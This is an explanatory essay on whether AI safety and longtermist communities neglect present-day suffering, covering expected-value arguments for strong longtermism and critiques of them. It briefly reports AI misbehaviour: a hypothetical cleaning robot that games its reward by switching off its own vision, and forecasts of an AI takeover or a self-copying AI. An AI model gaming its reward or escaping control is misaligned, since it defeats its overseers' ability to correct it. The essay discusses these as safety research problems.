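# Whether AI safety and longtermist communities neglect present-day suffering, and whether near-term problems are practice for long-run ones

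## The communities, the charge and the practice argument

Since about 2014, people who worry most about what artificial intelligence (AI) may do to humanity as a whole have disagreed with people who worry most about what it already does to particular groups. Their dispute is part of an older one over how much anyone should do for future generations while people alive today are poor, ill or badly treated. Critics say people who work on existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) neglect people who suffer now. Some also argue that this neglect is self-defeating, because people improve a solution only by trying it on problems whose results they can see, and nobody can see how work on the far future turns out.

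### Who the communities are

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. It took shape among scholars at Oxford. The movement's introductory essay, *What is effective altruism?*, lists causes as varied as mosquito nets against malaria, campaigns against factory farming, preparation for pandemics, and research on AI. Members look for large problems that others neglect and where extra effort would make progress. Nets are the standard example. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that they save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments of rich countries will typically spend over $1 million to save a life.

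Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism is the more demanding view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people make today. Some effective altruists hold one of these views, while others hold neither and give to malaria nets or animal welfare.

AI safety is the research and policy community that works mainly on catastrophic failure or misuse of advanced AI. Much of its technical work is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI ethics is the research and policy community that works mainly on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that both names mislead a little. Longtermism is itself a position in ethics,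 and biased police software is a safety problem for anyone it singles out.

Bristow and colleagues describe the stereotypes of the two camps in order to challenge them, but they do find real differences. Perhaps the deepest is over whether developers will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. People in AI safety generally think they will, while people in AI ethics think this is very unlikely or impossible for the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in their values. People in AI safety lean utilitarian and try to protect the greatest number, including future people, whereas people in AI ethics prioritize those who carry the heaviest burdens now. Still, plenty of people fit neither stereotype, and both camps doubt that technology companies take responsibility seriously, want regulation, and fear that flaws in today's systems will be hard to undo later.

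Nobody has to be a longtermist to work on AI safety, because concern for people alive today can be reason enough. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, and concluded that anyone under about fifty might die of it.

Alexander also built a case in which longtermism would change the verdict. It uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain is worth 100 million lives. A 1% chance of preventing a war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth is worth the same. Someone who counts only people alive now should be indifferent between the two, but a longtermist should much prefer the chance to prevent the war,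 because extinction would also rule out every later generation. Alexander admits that he rigged the numbers, and he doubts that such choices come up. He estimates that a one-in-a-million chance of averting an apocalypse is worth about 7,000 present lives, which good health charities could save for $30 million. A longtermist could in theory pay far more for that chance. In practice, Alexander says, nobody can calculate odds that small, and $30 million ought to buy a larger reduction in risk anyway.

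In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about public policy. They base the case for preventing catastrophes on ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They think a prominent longtermist argument goes too far because it implies that governments should reduce existential risk even if this demands extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which no democracy could adopt as policy.

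William MacAskill, the philosopher who proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017, objected in a comment on Alexander's essay. He wrote that people who join AI safety out of fear for their own lives may leave if AI progress slows and the danger recedes. Others may decide that the benefits of advanced AI to themselves outweigh a small risk, and try to speed it up. He seems right that fear for one's own life and concern for the long-term future could later lead people to act differently. For now, both are often reasons to do the same work, so an argument against longtermism is not enough to refute the case for AI safety.

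### Two meanings of present-day suffering

Present-day suffering is harm to people and animals alive now, whether AI causes it or not. Critics from AI ethics usually mean the part that AI causes. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) give the usual examples: loss of privacy, algorithmic bias, accidents with self-driving cars, and autonomous weapons. Critics of longtermism more often mean poverty, disease and the treatment of animals. Over 700 million people live on less than $1.90 a day, according to the movement's introductory essay, and nearly 10 billion animals a year pass through American factory farms.

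The difference matters because an answer to one complaint may not address the other. A foundation that buys malaria nets and also pays for alignment research can answer the charge that it ignores the poor, but it still has no answer for a defendant who gets a longer sentence because of a biased risk score. A researcher who studies biased risk scores may do nothing about malaria, though few people accuse her of neglecting it.

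### Neglect, distraction and practice

Three questions tend to travel together in this debate, and they need different evidence.

The charge of neglect is that these communities give too little to relieve present suffering. Spending records can show how much they give, and surveys can show how much their members would like to give. Whether that is too little depends on what people owe to the living, the unborn and animals, so establishing neglect also requires a moral argument for giving more.

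The distraction claim is that talk of existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. Anyone who makes this causal claim has to show that present harms would get more of either if the talk stopped. A donor who spends nothing on algorithmic bias may be neglecting it without distracting anybody, since the money might otherwise have gone to malaria nets or been saved. Experiments that compare people who read warnings of extinction with people who don't provide direct evidence. Counts of papers or news stories over time are weaker evidence because so much else changes in the same years. Bristow and colleagues note that one thing the camps dispute is whether the two causes draw on a fixed pool of attention or resources.

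The practice argument is that work on near-term problems lets people test and correct solutions that long-run problems will need. It depends on transfer, or how well lessons from one problem apply to another. Good evidence would be a method developed on a weak AI system that also worked on a much stronger one, or a government that learned to handle a large emergency from a run of small ones. But people can interpret the same finding in opposite ways. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) ask whether failures in present AI systems are small-scale previews of later alignment problems or whether that extrapolation is unwarranted, and they suspect that the camps disagree about what would count as evidence.

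A longtermist can accept the practice argument without changing her values. If the argument holds, she has a reason to work on some present problem even if she cares only about the distant future, though not necessarily on the problem that hurts the most people. The best practice for alignment might be studying a toy robot that exploits loopholes in its task, and the practice argument alone gives her no reason to work on malaria instead.

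### How the dispute grew

In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste," the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that because so many people could live in the future, a utilitarian should care above all about making sure humanity survives. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied this worry to AI, and famous admirers helped bring it to a large public.

Research agendas followed. In 2015 Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark published a list of research priorities for beneficial AI, sorted under short-term and long-term headings. A year later six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to do without the division. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, picked five problems on which experiments could start at once and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot:

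- It might knock over a vase because that is quicker (a side effect).
- If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking).
- It has to judge which objects are rubbish when people can check its choices only now and then (scalable oversight).
- It might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet while trying out new ways to mop (unsafe exploration).
- Habits that it learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

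Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent machines often led to needless speculation. They expected the safety problems of existing systems to matter more as AI grew more capable, which is the technical form of the practice argument.

Meanwhile, the AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford of Microsoft wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that fear of superintelligence was a distraction from the discrimination already present in AI systems. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to the radically transformative AI that may come later.

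Baum's division between presentists and futurists only roughly matches the one between AI ethics and AI safety. Some of his futurists just want to build a machine with general intelligence, and many of his presentists are engineers who avoid speculation because it is untestable and could damage their reputations. Neither motive requires much concern about harm. Baum noticed an irony among the futurists who do have a moral motive. The principle that all lives count equally makes racial bias in sentencing wrong, but it also leads some of them to set aside racial bias in favour of the far larger number of people still to come.

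Baum proposed a different division, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. Societalists could then work together whether they focused on present or future AI. Policy work on present AI would train lawyers and officials who will be needed later, some technical research would apply to both present and future AI, and a habit of caring about social effects, once established among researchers, might last until more dangerous systems arrived. Baum compared this last possibility to the durability of norms against slavery and racism. He had no measurements to support it, and the analogy is loose, since those norms took generations and much conflict to establish.

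Others also tried to reconcile the two camps. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) called the perceived disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake. Stix and Maas suggested that the camps could agree on particular policies while leaving their deeper disagreements unresolved, as courts and legislatures often do. They warned that policymakers start to see a community that quarrels in public as a set of interest groups.

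Hilary Greaves and MacAskill had set out a formal case for strong longtermism, and in 2020 Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg attacked it, arguing partly that it cuts moral reasoning off from problems where mistakes can be seen. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, and researchers who study present harms objected that it focused on speculative dangers. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

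### Why "near-term" and "long-term" no longer fit

Long before the forecasts changed, Prunkl and Whittlestone had argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate at least four things. *Capabilities* is whether the AI exists now or is much more advanced. *Impacts* is whether the effects are immediate or reach far into the future. *Certainty* is how well anyone understands the problem, and *extremity* is whether a researcher looks at harms of every size or prioritizes very large ones. Each is a matter of degree. Writers switch between them without noticing. For example, one guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by date, as those society faces today, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly with more advanced AI.

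The confusion can lead people to assume that only advanced AI has long-term effects, and then nobody studies what today's systems may do over decades, such as entrench an inequality that later becomes irreversible. It also leads people to argue past each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but, as Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied, Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and how tractable the problem was, and they suggest that the main division between the camps may be over whether to prioritize extreme harms or well-understood ones.

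By late 2026 the forecast dates had moved earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They meant, roughly, an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would come before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the one who expected the superhuman researcher soonest had given only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the work.

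Not everyone who fears advanced AI goes that far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of the superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and complained that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline. But he also reported that Paul Christiano, one of the six researchers behind the cleaning robot example, now thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months.

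On such forecasts, a person who fears extinction can be worried about the near term. She still differs from a critic in AI ethics in how certain and how extreme the harms she worries about are and, to a shrinking degree, in how capable the AI systems involved are. The charge that she sacrifices living people to hypothetical descendants loses most of its force, since the people she is trying to save are alive. But she can still be accused of overlooking people who are already being harmed, and that charge may become stronger, because urgency gives her a ready excuse to put everything else off.

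Short forecasts strengthen the practice argument in one way and weaken it in another. Researchers can now experiment on systems much closer to the ones they fear than anything available in 2016, which makes it more plausible that what they learn will transfer. But they may have only a year or two to learn from their mistakes.

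## The moral calculation that puts the far future first

Greaves and MacAskill argue for strong longtermism by comparing what a sum of money can do for people alive now with what it might do for everyone who could live later. They circulated the argument in 2019 as a draft paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, and released a heavily revised version in 2021. In the draft, an imaginary philanthropist named Shivani has $10,000 to spend on whatever would most improve the world. Greaves and MacAskill think she should choose mainly by considering the far future, which they take to begin about a hundred years from now.

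### The premises

The argument starts from the number of people who could live in the future. In the draft, Greaves and MacAskill assume that at least a quadrillion (10¹⁵) people are still to come, in expectation. They give civilization a 1% chance of lasting the billion years or so that Earth stays habitable, with 10 billion people in each century. Because this is an expected value, even someone who thinks humanity has a 99% chance of dying out soon can accept it. In the revision, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) raised their main estimate to 10²⁴, because people might settle other planets and conscious minds might run on computers. They also gave a low estimate of 10¹⁸, and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴ for the case where humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years.

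Next, they assume that a benefit counts the same whenever it arrives, and they say that nearly all moral philosophers agree. The argument fails without this assumption. If welfare lost 1% of its value each year, the first century would hold about 63% of the total, even in an endless future with a constant population. Economists are less united than philosophers. In a survey that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% of experts on discounting favoured a rate of about zero, and the median among the others was 1%.

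Some present action must also have lasting effects. Most effects fade, and in the draft Greaves and MacAskill said the most serious objection to their view was that all of them might. They respond by looking for conditions that tend to persist once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest case, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Another might be a world government with an AI police force, because no rival state or rebellion could remove it. An advanced AI that kept copying itself and its goals might also persist. If Shivani can use her money to make the world slightly more likely to enter a better one of these conditions instead of a worse one, the effect of her money will last.

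The argument still requires that the best far-future project do more expected good per dollar than the best near-term one. Greaves and MacAskill give a general reason to expect this. Voters, companies and most donors prefer results they can see soon, so the best long-term projects are probably still short of money. But Greaves and MacAskill accept that the argument ultimately depends on the numerical estimates.

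### The sentence about the first hundred years

In the draft, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that, as a first step and in many cases, people judging an action can "simply ignore all the effects" it has within 100 or even 1,000 years, treating short-run effects as little more than tie-breakers. Masrani, in *Against longtermism*, took this to mean that people should just ignore what happens in those years, which leaves out both qualifications. Greaves and MacAskill reasoned that if far-future effects are so much larger, ranking options by those effects alone will usually identify the best ones. Still, this shortcut was bound to alarm people because it sets aside the whole lifetime of everyone now living.

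The 2021 revision omits the sentence. Greaves and MacAskill instead say that one can begin the search for near-best options by looking only at far-future effects, which is milder in tone but much the same in substance. More substantially, they now count only far-future benefits that are available without net harm in the near future, and they deny that near-term benefits are small in absolute terms. A chapter under the same title later appeared in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

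### What $10,000 buys

The draft's most striking example is about AI. Suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, and that smaller sums do proportionately less. Since $10,000 is a hundred-thousandth of $1 billion, the sum is:

expected lives saved by $10,000 = people counted × risk removed by $1 billion ÷ 100,000

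With a quadrillion people, that comes to 100,000 expected lives. At the draft's figure of $3,500 per life saved, $10,000 spent on malaria nets saves about three lives.

By this calculation, funding AI safety saves 35,000 times as many lives in expectation as spending the same money on nets. With the other assumptions unchanged, nets would save more only if $1 billion in AI safety grants lowered the risk by less than about 3 in 10 billion. But Shivani will almost certainly save nobody by funding AI safety. She gets a one in ten billion chance of making the difference for a quadrillion people, whereas a donor who pays for enough nets can be fairly confident that a few more children will live.

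In the revision, Greaves and MacAskill worked through more examples, this time in lives saved per $100. Bed nets, at an updated cost of $4,000 per life saved, save 0.025 lives per $100.

| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
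| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the smallest estimate of the future, finding the remaining asteroids does far worse than bed nets, and preparing for pandemics does slightly worse. Of the projects a donor can still fund, only AI safety does better than nets, and Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. They start from expert estimates of a 1–10% chance of an AI catastrophe, cut this to 0.1% to be cautious, and estimate that $1 billion would remove at least 1% of that risk. A reader who uses the smallest estimate of the future therefore ends up relying on the least certain figures in the paper.

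### Counting only people alive now

If the calculation counts only the 8 billion people alive today instead of a quadrillion, spending $10,000 on AI safety saves 0.8 expected lives, and spending it on nets saves more than three times as many. But the two are now close enough for ordinary disagreement to change the result. AI safety overtakes nets once $1 billion removes about 0.0036 percentage points of risk, less than four times the draft's assumed reduction. Scott Alexander's figure of $30 million for a one-in-a-million reduction implies nearly the same threshold.

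GiveWell's newer estimate of the cost of saving a life is about $5,500, which is higher than the figure in the draft. At that cost, $10,000 spent on nets saves 1.8 lives, and the threshold for AI safety falls to about 0.0023 percentage points. Because the calculation includes a quadrillion people, the change makes no practical difference.

A case for AI safety that rests on people alive today depends on how much risk the money removes. If a donor puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and accepts that $1 billion would avert one catastrophe in a hundred, that sum would cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points. Her $10,000 share would save an expected 40 lives, so she should fund AI safety. A donor who puts the risk at 0.1% would save an expected 0.8 lives and should buy bed nets instead. The one-in-a-hundred estimate matters as much as the risk. Greaves and MacAskill chose it when the only major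 foundation with a focus on advanced AI was spending under $30 million a year on it, and they expect each further dollar to achieve less as a field grows.

The calculation also slightly overstates the case for AI safety. A child saved from malaria has more years ahead of her than the average person, and if the catastrophe is decades away, many of today's 8 billion people will have died of something else first.

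### Guesses and tiny probabilities

Nobody measured the 0.001 percentage points, and Greaves and MacAskill have some sympathy with the complaint that such numbers are arbitrary. They reply that bed nets would save more lives per dollar only if the numbers were unreasonable. For example, if the future held only 10¹⁴ people, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and a billion dollars removed only 0.001% of that chance, AI safety would save 0.001 lives per $100. They admit this reply is contentious, and add that if Shivani distrusts every estimate, she can pay for research into better ones or save her money until a good opportunity appears.

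This is a good reply to someone who only thinks the estimates are too high, because they would have to be too high by a factor of tens of thousands. It is weaker against the objection that nobody can tell a one in 100,000 effect from a one in 10 billion effect without a record of successes and failures to check against. That objection is close to Masrani and Chugg's point about error correction.

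Even a donor who trusts the probabilities may not want to stake lives on such small ones. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but whoever takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Greaves and MacAskill call this objection one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail.

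Greaves and MacAskill base part of their defence on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Any rule that ranks gambles consistently and avoids such long shots must sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because the chance of winning is very slightly lower. That seems hard to justify too. Greaves and MacAskill also point out that a whole society faces better odds. People wear helmets against one-in-a-million risks, and spending $1 billion might have a one in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe. They concede that the case is less clear for a single donor like Shivani. Counting only people alive today does not help her, because her gift still has only a one in ten billion chance of mattering.

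### Effects that fade, cancel or backfire

Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, argues that far-future effects outweigh everything else in far fewer decisions than longtermists suppose. He grants them one good case, the Spaceguard Survey, which the US Congress funded. Since the 1990s it has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. He accepts this case because astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, past impacts left evidence, and humanity could survive for a very long time if it avoids extinction.

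Most decisions lack these advantages. Large lasting effects seem to be rare, and economists often find none even after events that seemed sure to have them. Hiroshima and Nagasaki were back to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and half a century after the bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the areas hit hardest did not differ measurably from the rest in poverty or population. There are some disputed exceptions, such as lower trust in the African regions that suffered most from the slave trade.

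Good and bad possibilities also partly cancel when nobody can predict which will happen. Few researchers have checked the accuracy of forecasts even over 20 or 30 years, and it is still hard to say whether Rome's sack of Carthage was good for the world. People can also choose only among options they have thought of. Thorstad imagines that saving the sight of seventeen particular children on exactly the right days would change the course of history, but no donor knows who those children are.

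Thorstad's most telling example from AI is OpenAI. Effective altruists put at least $30 million into the company, hoping to make the industry more careful. Many came to think it had not been a strong advocate for safety, and in late 2023 they lost their place on its board. Thorstad thinks the money may have helped build dangerous systems. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill named OpenAI as a place where Shivani could fund work on safe AI.

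He also argues that if the risk of catastrophe is low, it will be hard to find one to prevent, and if the risk is high, preventing one gains less than it seems to, because another will probably follow. As a rough example, with a 10% risk of extinction in every century, humanity can expect to last about ten more centuries, which means some 100 billion future people instead of a quadrillion. Shivani's $10,000 then saves 10 expected lives. That is still more than nets would save, but moderate doubt about the grants would erase the advantage. To get the enormous numbers back, longtermists have to argue that the danger is temporary and that people who get through it will be much safer.

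Longtermists have a better answer to the objection that the harm from safety work could cancel out the good. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to insist that safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. On the draft's numbers, the harm would have to cancel all but one part in 35,000 of the good before bed nets became the better use of money. Donors who count only people alive today don't have that much room for error, and need to believe that safety work does clearly more good than harm.

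Thorstad thinks longtermists have to make the case for reducing existential risk separately for each decision, though he does not claim to have refuted it. Greaves has since moved somewhat in the same direction. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, she and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments establish a minimal longtermism, which falls short of more sweeping versions.

### Adding up small benefits

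Some philosophers reject adding up benefits across people, as all these calculations do. On a non-aggregative view, one should meet the strongest individual claim however many weaker claims compete with it, so giving lollipops to any number of people could not justify leaving someone to die. Partially aggregative views allow adding when the harms are similar in seriousness, so ten people facing severe disability can outweigh one facing death, but a million people with headaches cannot.

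Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, imagines two donors with $1 million each. Lisa can save one person's life now or set up a foundation that will treat minor ailments for hundreds of years and reach at least a million people. Sarah can donate to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to extremely poor families, and would help about a thousand households. Or she can donate to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does basic research on AI, and would give a vast number of future people a very small chance of much better lives.

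A strong longtermist should set up the foundation and fund the research, while someone who rejects aggregation should save the one life. On the version of the latter view that Heikkinen finds most plausible, they should also give the cash, because a particular person who is certain to benefit has a stronger claim than someone with a tiny chance of a similar benefit.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would imply that Britons had no duty to fight in the Second World War and that citizens have no duty to vote, since each could expect to do next to nothing for any particular person. They think people clearly do have a duty to act in at least some such cases. They concede in a footnote that none of these people is giving up a chance to save many identified lives. This is a large concession because someone who chooses the far future over the present may be giving up such a chance.

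The objection also counts against malaria nets. Charities hand out hundreds of nets for each life saved, so each net has only a small chance of saving its recipient's life. Greaves and MacAskill noted in the draft that someone who cares about each individual's prospects should therefore prefer giving cash to known recipients. The objection applies to AI safety too if donors count only people alive today. If a billion dollars reduces risk by 0.001 percentage points, each person's chance of survival improves by one in 100,000, which is a weak claim compared with that of a child who will otherwise die. Heikkinen concludes that longtermists should stop trying to accommodate such views and argue against them instead.

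### Duties to people alive now

An option can be best without being a duty, and people may have special duties to those around them. But Greaves and MacAskill argue that one ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is fairly minor, and no serious moral prohibition stands in the way. They compare this to wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. Shivani has already decided to give her money away, so choosing one charity over another requires little further sacrifice.

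A debt to the poor may be a reason not to put the far future first. If rich countries helped make poor ones poor, money for the poor is partly a debt, and debtors usually cannot cancel what they owe by giving the money to a better cause. Greaves and MacAskill treat poverty relief as a benefit to weigh against other benefits. They consider giving extra weight to people alive today, but doubt that any plausible weight would be large enough to change their conclusion. On the draft's figures for AI, the weight would have to be about 35,000 to one.

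Another way to favour the living is to take the "person-affecting" view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this view, the quadrillion future people give no reason to prevent extinction, because people who are never born aren't harmed by it. Greaves and MacAskill respond by pointing to disasters that leave a large population living badly, such as a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI. In one example from the draft, spending $10,000 on preventing great-power war and designing better world institutions does as much good as saving 100 lives, assuming a 1% chance of a world government within a century and several other guesses. They similarly argue that putting the worst-off first need not favour the living, because some future people may be even worse off than today's poorest.

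### Crary and Torres on who benefits

Political critics of longtermism object more to how people can use the argument than to its steps. In *Against longtermism*, Émile Torres, who once published a book defending longtermism, calls it "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" and argues that putting humanity's potential above all else makes harm to actual people more likely.

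An earlier Torres essay for the magazine Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), opens with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who had said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless there was a runaway scenario. Torres thinks longtermism serves "the social preferences of elites". In a passage on the Second World War and the Holocaust, Torres says longtermists trivialize past atrocities and give themselves a "moral excuse" to play down future ones.

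The arithmetic does favor the far future. The 8 billion people alive today amount to fewer than one for every 100,000 in a future population of a quadrillion, so any disaster that spares the species can look small. Greaves and MacAskill deny that this justifies atrocities. They argue that the good long-run results of the French Revolution would not excuse the guillotine, because prohibitions on such acts are close to absolute and France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. But this reply addresses killing people, and the charge of neglect is about leaving them to die. Their argument does imply that Shivani, their hypothetical donor, should pass up saving about three people for a one in ten billion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

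Tallinn's remark is weaker evidence. In their draft, Greaves and MacAskill listed climate change among the lasting harms that Shivani could fight and named two organizations she could fund. They dropped climate change as an example in the 2021 revision. Whether longtermist donors neglect the living depends on what they spend, which nobody can infer from the argument.

The philosopher Alice Crary criticizes all of effective altruism, the movement that longtermism came from. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) calls it a "utilitarianism-inspired philanthropic programme". The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* quotes her charge that it is a philosophy for "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address". In April 2026 she extended her criticism to the AI industry in a talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*.

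This argument could be true even though it suits rich people. But its convenience is a reason to look hard at the estimates of what a grant for AI safety achieves, because they are the steps with the least evidence, where wishful thinking is hardest to catch.

Crary's complaint does not favour malaria nets either, since nets leave the institutions behind poverty as they are, and the comparison omits political reform. Greaves and MacAskill treat nets as roughly the most good a near-term project can do, but they admit that a more speculative project might do better. A campaign to change trade rules or bring down a corrupt government could be one. Anyone who accepts guesses about AI grants has no good reason to reject guesses about such campaigns. If a quadrillion future people are counted, reform would need to do about 35,000 times as much good as nets to match AI safety. If only the living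 count, it would need to do 14 to 22 times as much, depending on the cost of saving a life with nets, for the donor who puts the risk at 5%.

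## The argument that solutions must be tested on present problems

In two essays published at the end of 2020, Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg argued that people who turn away from present problems lose their main way of finding out that they are wrong. They think this is a more fundamental problem with longtermism than its unreliable numbers.

### The argument in four steps

Critics of longtermism usually object that nobody can reliably affect the far future. Chugg (2020), in *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, agreed but thought this let longtermism off too lightly, as a fine ideal that happens to be out of reach. He wanted to show that the ideal itself does damage. His argument is roughly this:

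1. People make mistakes, so their solutions contain errors that they did not foresee.
2. The only reliable way to find those errors is to look at what happens when people act on the solutions.
3. The results of work aimed at the far future come too late for anyone to correct that work.
4. So people who ignore present problems for the sake of the far future destroy the means by which they could make progress.

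Chugg's examples of unforeseen errors include painkillers that led to an opioid epidemic and cars that led to car crashes. He doesn't regret either invention, since new problems are typically milder than the ones they replace, and people who notice them can work on them next. He thinks morality improves in the same way. Nobody could have seen the need for an eight-hour working day before the industrial revolution, or foreseen factory farming a thousand years ago.

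*More Against Longtermism* (Ball, 2022) quotes a later essay in which Chugg imagines someone in the year 1000 trying to influence the present, whose problems that person would not recognize. Future problems depend on solutions that nobody has found yet, so nobody can list them now. Chugg says that if people had adopted longtermism a century ago, they would have ignored measles, HIV/AIDS and factory farming. That is hard to know, since a longtermist in 1920, just after the great influenza pandemic, might well have put infectious disease first.

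In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* (2021), Masrani argued that a randomized trial can show that a theory fails but can never prove that a treatment works, since a theory that passes has only survived so far. He took an example from a talk by Hilary Greaves. It seemed plausible that many teenage girls in poor countries miss school because of their periods, but in at least one study, giving them free sanitary products did not improve attendance. Without the trial, a charity could have handed out the products for years in the belief that it was keeping girls in school, and nobody can run a trial like that on a plan for the year 3000.

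### Popper's concrete evils

Both men draw on Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who held that knowledge grows when people make guesses and try hard to refute them. He took much the same approach to politics, favouring what he called "piecemeal social engineering", which China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies* describes as constantly trying out new ideas and dropping the ones that fail.

Masrani (2020), in *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, quoted at length from Popper's *Utopia and Violence* (1948). Popper urged people to fight concrete evils directly, for instance poverty with a minimum income and disease with hospitals, instead of working towards a distant ideal society.

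Popper had two kinds of reason for this, one about knowledge and one about duty. People who are poor, ill or at war can describe what they suffer, so others can propose a remedy and watch for worse evils it might cause, but nobody can report from an ideal society that does not exist. On duty, he wrote that "no generation must be sacrificed for the sake of future generations", and that people's immediate duties are to the present generation and the next.

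In *Thoughts on "A case against strong longtermism" (Masrani)*, a detailed reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, MichaelA (2021) observed that the final passage of Masrani's essay seems to concern duty. It gives no reason to think that longtermism would have bad consequences. The reading is fair, and Masrani had just told MichaelA that the passage expressed his central point.

A critic might object to longtermism because duties to the living come first, or because work on the distant future lacks feedback. The first objection would hold even for somebody who could see the future perfectly, while a good forecast or an early test would ease the second. Chugg relies only on the second. He agrees with Greaves and MacAskill that welfare counts the same whenever it occurs, and says that time matters only because of how people solve problems. In the discussion of Chugg's essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt,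 a longtermist, pointed out that someone could assume longtermism is true and make the same argument as a worry that longtermism defeats itself. Chugg agreed. A longtermist therefore can't dismiss his argument as a difference in values.

### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The argument can be read as strong advice to work only on present problems, or as weaker advice to keep doing some work whose results people can see. Chugg often seems to favor the strong version. He says near-term problems are the only problems there are, that everything else is a guess about what the future might hold, and that working on such guesses is "actively harmful".

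His premises support only the weak version. Most projects aimed at the far future have earlier results that people can check. Nobody will ever see the impact that an asteroid survey prevented, but astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and check their predicted orbits. A laboratory preparing for an engineered plague can measure how quickly it produces a vaccine against ordinary flu. Nobody can check the last link, from those results to a better far future. That link is short for asteroids, where it rests on well-understood physics, but very long for a project to design better world institutions.

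People also have good reason to do some things whose outcome they will never learn, such as writing a will. One commenter on Chugg's essay suggested that the two sides were talking past each other, because Chugg and Masrani were asking how people create knowledge while their critics were asking how to decide before that knowledge arrives. For example, a donor deciding whether to give $1 million to preventing nuclear war or to something else can't wait until somebody has run an experiment.

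To reach the strong conclusion, Chugg would also need to claim that work does no good on average if people can't see its final results, or that such work always takes attention from work that does more good. He asserts something like the second claim when he calls attention zero-sum.

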